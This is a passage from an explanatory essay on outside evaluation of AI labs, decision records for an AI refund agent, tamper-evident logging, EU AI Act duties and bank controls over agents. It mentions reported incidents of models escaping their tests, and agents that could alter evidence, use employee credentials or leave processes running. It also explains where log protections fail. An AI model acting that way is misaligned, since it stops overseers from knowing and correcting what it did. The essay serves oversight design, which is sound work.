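Other evaluators have weaker terms. CNA describes three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after its current review.

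OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. None of the assessors has the main job Amodei described, checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

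The White House accord of September 2026 covers more companies in less detail. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the committee receives reports from the other three and ensures that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method.

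| Outside check | Who chooses it | What it can see | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with some exceptions | No, but it can publish its findings |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Material agreed in advance for each study | No |
| Auditor under the accord | The company | Enough to assess the company's controls, with the details left open | The accord gives it no such power |
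| Board committee under the accord | The company | Reports from staff and from outside evaluators | It must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord doesn't mention stopping |
| Agency that Amodei wants | The government | Results of compulsory tests by qualified outsiders | Yes |

The last row comes from The Decoder, which reports that Amodei wants an agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. For every check that exists today, the company being checked chose who does the checking.

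Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That is a good standard, but an unpaid evaluator that hopes for another year of access still has a reason to be lenient. thezvi thinks the work of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates has an obvious conflict of interest, though turning down the offer counts in Goodfire's favour.

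In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back.

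The point about authority is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after an unwelcome report, but Anthropic could end METR's access. METR could then tell everyone, and the risk of that embarrassment gives the arrangement some force. But embarrassment works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and the public most needs a check on the companies that don't. The social ties are harder to avoid, since few people know how to evaluate these models and many of them know each other. Public disclosure would help, as would a rule that close friends and partners don't evaluate each other's work.

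Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point from the evaluators' side. Embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo proposes that a developer state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, then report publicly on them. This would make it harder for a company to publish a reassuring summary of a study that never tested the main question.

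Laws could fix some of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that requires risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The Decoder lists Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency bills that Anthropic has backed, and reports that Amodei no longer considers transparency enough. California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. That could discourage misconduct, but it wouldn't give auditors the power to stop a release.

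In a second post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits but asks who would conduct them, who would decide what a risk report must contain, and what would happen if it fell short. One answer would be to collect a levy from all the large laboratories and have a public body assign the evaluators. A laboratory could not then choose its evaluators or stop paying them. Legally requiring laboratories to wait for the evaluators' report before a release would also give the findings weight without making the evaluators responsible for the decision.

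### Do only insiders know enough?

The main objection is that outsiders will decide badly. The people who trained a model know its quirks and which tests are misleading, and they can respond within minutes. An outside evaluator who arrives for six weeks may worry about the wrong things, or delay a release that would have fixed a security flaw. An evaluator with an employee's access can also leak secrets, which is one reason Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from people who may later evaluate a competitor.

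The objection is right that insiders know more, but they can supply the evidence without also making the decision. A surgeon knows more about her operations than the hospital's review board does, and the board can still ask her to explain an unusual number of deaths. Embedding evaluators in a company is an attempt to narrow this gap in knowledge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that embedded evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

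Aghion and Tirole's model suggests a limit to this reply. If evaluators see only what the laboratory's staff select for them, the staff keep the real authority over the conclusion. Evaluators therefore need to choose some of their own tests and talk to people the laboratory didn't pick.

I think the best division of authority depends on which decision the approver's interest favours. A laboratory usually has an interest in continuing, so its own staff can safely have the power to stop without anyone else's consent. An independent person is most useful for deciding whether to continue after a serious warning. Insiders can then act quickly on what they know, and outside review delays only the decisions that the company had a reason to rush.

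### Protecting people who stop work or report a problem

Insiders' knowledge is useful only if they can share it safely. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, a developer can't punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who reported the problem informed about what happens next.

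This protects people who report a danger, but not necessarily those who stop work because of one. An engineer who halts an expensive training run on a reasonable suspicion that turns out to be wrong may have disclosed nothing. The law's list of recipients also doesn't mention outside evaluators, so an employee who speaks frankly to one may be taking a risk.

That risk has arisen in practice. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face intrusion. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he expects them to make other employees more cautious with evaluators. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access.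 He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, as CNA reports. An evaluator who interviews 20 people in private can describe a problem without revealing who mentioned it. This is much harder if the company must first confirm what the employee said. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo requires such confirmation unless Apollo can establish the information another way.

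The refund company is far too small for SB 53 to apply, but its on-call engineer faces the same pressure when she stops an agent that the system owner is proud of. The company can promise in writing not to penalise anyone for stopping the agent in good faith, even if the alarm was false. The system owner shouldn't write her performance review or decide whether a stop was in good faith, because he has an interest in the answer. The director who settles disputes about restarts could do both.

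## What records show who decided?

To settle a dispute at the refund company, the director needs evidence of who decided what. The payment system already keeps an activity log. Suppose one line records that on 3 November 2026, at 14:15, an account named "support" paid $480 to customer 20417. From this line, the director can tell that the account made the payment, but not whether a person or an agent was using it, who had authorised the payment, or what the approver had seen.

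Giving the agent its own account shows whether the agent took an action. CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC advised in August that actions should be attributable to a particular system or user. Showing the authority and evidence behind an action requires a fuller record.

### What ordinary logs leave out

Existing agent logs often lack the information needed to check even simple rules. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that replayed agents' logs through a program that checks the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never times, so the program couldn't check a rule such as "the controller approves before the payment leaves" and could only flag risky types of action.

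*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a log format for agents that delegate tasks to each other. It has fields for both agents, the task, the permissions, the time and the outcome, but none for who approved the task or what that person saw. Such a log could help an engineer trace a fault, but it wouldn't show a director who approved a refund.

A logged approval may also prove very little. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. Its agent emails an attachment to an outside address after someone clicks a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation under a user's name, but the separate server that issues the firm's permissions has none for this email. The only evidence of approval comes from the software that needed the approval. Zhao cites a draft internet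 standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

Zhao proposes fixing this by having the separate server record the approval and tie it to the exact recipient and attachment. The refund company's payment system should likewise record that the finance controller approved $480 for customer 20417. If it records only that she clicked "Approve", the agent could use her approval of a $48 refund to pay $480.

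### A record of one refund

Customer 20417 is American, and the company bills her in dollars, with the same numerical limits as in euros. She agreed to pay $90 a month, but the company charged her $130 a month from November 2025 to October 2026. The agent multiplied the $40 difference by 12 and proposed a refund of $480. On 20 November, someone in finance noticed that she had moved on 1 May to a larger plan that cost $130 a month. The company had owed her only $240, and she refuses to return the rest.

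A complete decision record for this refund might look like this. All the details are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay $480 to customer 20417, on the card that paid the charges |
| Agent and version | Refund agent, release 3.2, with the model version and instructions in use that day |
| Principal | The company; the support manager set the task |
| Delegation relied on | No. 112, from the support manager: up to $500 per refund, valid from 2 to 6 November; refunds above $200 also need the finance controller's approval |
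| Approver | Finance controller, under her own login |
| Evidence shown | Price charged: $130. Price agreed, from the billing records: $90. Months: 12. A link to the contract, which she didn't open |
| Declared interest | Controller: none. Support manager: a bonus for finishing the refunds by Friday |
| Time | Screen opened 14:05:31; approved 14:05:42; payment left the queue 14:15:42 |
| Outcome | Processor confirmed the payment; at 14:16 the agent emailed the customer that $480 was on its way |
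| Who could stop it | Anyone in support or finance, until 14:15:42 |
| Who could undo it | Finance controller, by asking the customer for repayment |
| Added 20 November | Finance found the change of plan; correct refund $240; customer disputes repayment |

The last row is a new entry. Nobody should edit the original, because the director needs to know what people knew on 3 November. For the same reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the whole chain of delegation as it stood at the time of the call. The support manager's signed credential expired on 6 November, so someone who looked up the agent's current permissions in December would find none.

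### Who allowed it, who could have known, and who may reverse it

The finance controller approved the refund herself, because the support manager had authorized the agent only to propose a payment of this size. Her approval covered this amount and this customer, given the facts at the time. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an approval should lapse when something it depends on changes. If the customer had changed her plan during the payment's ten minutes in the queue, the system should have sent the refund back for a new decision.

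The controller couldn't have known from her screen that the refund was wrong, because the billing records still gave the old price and everything on the screen was consistent. She could have found the change of plan by opening the contract, but she spent 11 seconds on the request and didn't open it. Part of the responsibility therefore lies with whoever designed the screen and put the contract behind a link. We can't tell from the record what she understood or intended, and Zhao treats this as a limit that remains even when every log is complete.

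The engineer can correct the billing records, but only the finance controller may decide whether to ask for the $240. By the earlier rule, asking makes sense, since even a 60% chance of repayment is worth $144, far more than the cost of contacting one customer. But the controller approved the payment and has some interest in letting the matter drop, so the director should decide instead. The director will also need the 14:16 email, in which the customer was promised the full $480.

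### Protecting the record

The simplest protection is to keep the record where the agent can't change it. The payment system writes each entry, and the agent's account has no permission to edit or delete it. Otherwise, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, an attacker who took over the agent could erase the evidence of the takeover.

This doesn't protect the record from the company's own administrators. Hash chains help with that. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different string. In a chained log, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

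*h*₅₁ = H(*r*₅₁, *h*₅₀)

Here *r*₅₁ is the text of entry 51, and *h*₅₀ is the hash of entry 50. If someone changes $480 to $240 in entry 50, recomputing the hashes gives different values for that entry and every later one. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used linked hashes to timestamp documents. Later designs arrange the hashes in a tree, which makes checking much faster. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to confirm that a particular entry is present.

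An administrator who controls the whole log could still change entry 50 and recalculate every hash after it. To guard against this, the company can send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, every night. If the auditor received a hash at midnight on 3 November, nobody can later rewrite that day's entries without producing a hash that differs from the auditor's. Someone could still change entries made since the last hash was sent without being detected, so the company should send hashes more often if a few hours' entries could matter.

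| Protection | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log the agent can't edit | The agent didn't alter its entries afterwards | Whether an administrator did, and whether the entries were true |
| Digital signature | Someone or something used a particular key on exactly this content | Whether a person read the request |
| Hash chain | The entries still match the latest hash | Whether someone recalculated the whole chain |
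| Hash held by another party | The entries existed in this form when that party received the hash | Whether the log was complete or true |
| Separate record from the payment processor | Which payments really went out | Payments by any other route |

People easily read too much into signatures. If the controller's laptop signs automatically whenever she is logged in, a program on it could approve refunds while she is away. If she had to touch a physical security key to sign, the signature would be good evidence that someone was at the desk, but it wouldn't show that she had compared the prices.

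None of the first four protections can detect an entry that was never written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, protects only the events that reach the recorder and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. To find missing entries, the company has to compare its log with a record that someone else keeps. *Hearsay* (2026) compares the agent harness's own record with an independent log of everything that passes between the harness and the model. Events that appear only in the independent log are omissions, and events that appear only in the harness's record are inventions or alterations.

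The refund company can make the same comparison with the card processor's list of payments. Suppose it wants to show that a person approved every refund above $200 in November. A single such payment without an approval disproves the claim, if the approval log is complete for that day. To support the claim, the company has to match every such payment to an approval. If it has lost an hour of approvals in a move between servers, and no other payment has disproved the claim, Zhao would call the claim undecidable for the payments in that hour, which is more useful than assuming that a person approved them.

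These measures need not add much delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that checking actions before they run and keeping tamper-evident records of them added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible for a refund that waits ten minutes in a queue.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will make some logging compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires that a system be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records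 that financial law already requires. The duties begin on the same postponed dates as the Act's oversight rules.

These articles require much less than a decision record. Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't specify that a hiring agent's log must name the recruiter who approved a rejection. Zhao notes that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would prove a given claim about a system.

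Six months can also be too short. A rejected applicant may complain after seven months, when the company could lawfully have deleted the log. The words "under its control" matter if the vendor hosts the agent, because the vendor may then hold the most useful logs. The refund company should secure its own copy of them by contract.

### What developers disclose

A company choosing an agent will often struggle to find out what the agent records and how to stop it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms on which businesses build their own. They collected 45 pieces of information about each from public documents and demonstrations, up to the end of 2025.

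| What they found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| A detailed account of the agent's actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without a detailed account of tool use | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a usage limit | 12 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |

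The four agents without a documented way to stop them were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so an engineer who suspected one agent out of 12 would have to stop the other 11 too. Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 had no public information. The share was highest for the business platforms, at 66%.

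Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so an agent may have a control that its documentation doesn't mention. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some products have probably also changed since the end of 2025. Still, an on-call engineer can't rely on a control that the developer hasn't described.

Documentation that describes an approval step doesn't show that anyone approved a particular action. HubSpot's platform requires approval by default when a customer sets up an agent, but an agent that starts automatically can work in the background without approval. A buyer would learn more by asking the vendor for the complete record of one real action, with private details removed.

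### Banks move their logs out of reach

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) reports that several large and mid-sized American banks are tightening control of their own agents in response to the July incidents in which OpenAI's models escaped from their tests. The fuller text in Hindustan Times, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, describes banks separating activity records, passwords and critical security controls more firmly from their agents, so that an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did. One source said that banks also need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it.

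The banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. This is a sensible priority, because even a perfectly preserved log would record the agent's actions as the employee's. They are also reviewing controls that disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it created, which would help when those processes keep running after the agent has stopped.

All of this comes from unnamed sources, and some of it from only one. Some of the controls existed before July, and the banks have since tested or extended them. No bank has had such an incident yet, so there is no evidence of how well the records would work in one.

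### The costs of keeping records

Full logs quickly become too long to read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to capture an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. If 1,000 refunds produce 50 entries each, reading them at five seconds per entry takes about 69 hours. More material may not help readers either. In *Hearsay*, readers given the independent log answered questions no better than readers without it, and most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words. The log could prove that the agent had produced those words, but not that they were true.

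The company should therefore keep decision records separate from the detailed log and link the two. If 100 refunds need approval, there will be 100 decision records, which someone could review in an afternoon. Software can match payments to approvals, as *Hearsay* recommends for its two accounts, and people can check the mismatches and a small random sample. They can then consult the detailed log for the few cases that need it.

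Records also accumulate personal data. The refund record contains a customer's payments, and a hiring agent's log could contain whole CVs. Copies held by outsiders make deletion harder, especially on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that nobody can remove entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) keeps sensitive records off the blockchain and publishes only their hashes. An outsider could still guess a short entry, such as a payment amount, by hashing every likely amount until one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and can reveal one event without revealing the others. If each entry had its own key, the company could later destroy that key to make the entry unreadable, and the chain could still be verified.

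*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes showing different people different parts of the record. An auditor would see policy versions, credentials and overrides. A customer would see only the action that involved her, the reason given for it, who is responsible and how to object.

The staff who approve refunds have reason to worry about the timestamps. The 11 seconds are useful evidence in a dispute, but a manager could also use such figures to rank employees by speed, which would encourage the controller to rush. If the company rewarded slow approvals, she could leave each request open while she answered email. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, has a say over technical systems that can monitor their performance. Elsewhere, a company could agree with its staff to use individual timings only to investigate a particular refund, and otherwise to look at averages.

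A record can also protect whoever designed it. Suppose the system owner adds a box saying "I have checked the contract" that the controller must tick before each refund. She will tick it 100 times a day because the refunds can't go out otherwise, and the company will have 100 signed statements to use against her, though the ticks are no evidence that she checked anything. The software should record what it displayed and what she opened, and leave out statements she has no real choice about making.

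The record should also show the conditions the controller worked under, including the length of the queue and who chose the deadline and the screen layout. If 64 other refunds were waiting and the support manager wanted them all paid by Friday, her 11-second approval looks less like carelessness and more like keeping up with a pace someone else set. She should be able to add a reservation when she approves a refund, and keep a copy that her managers can't change.
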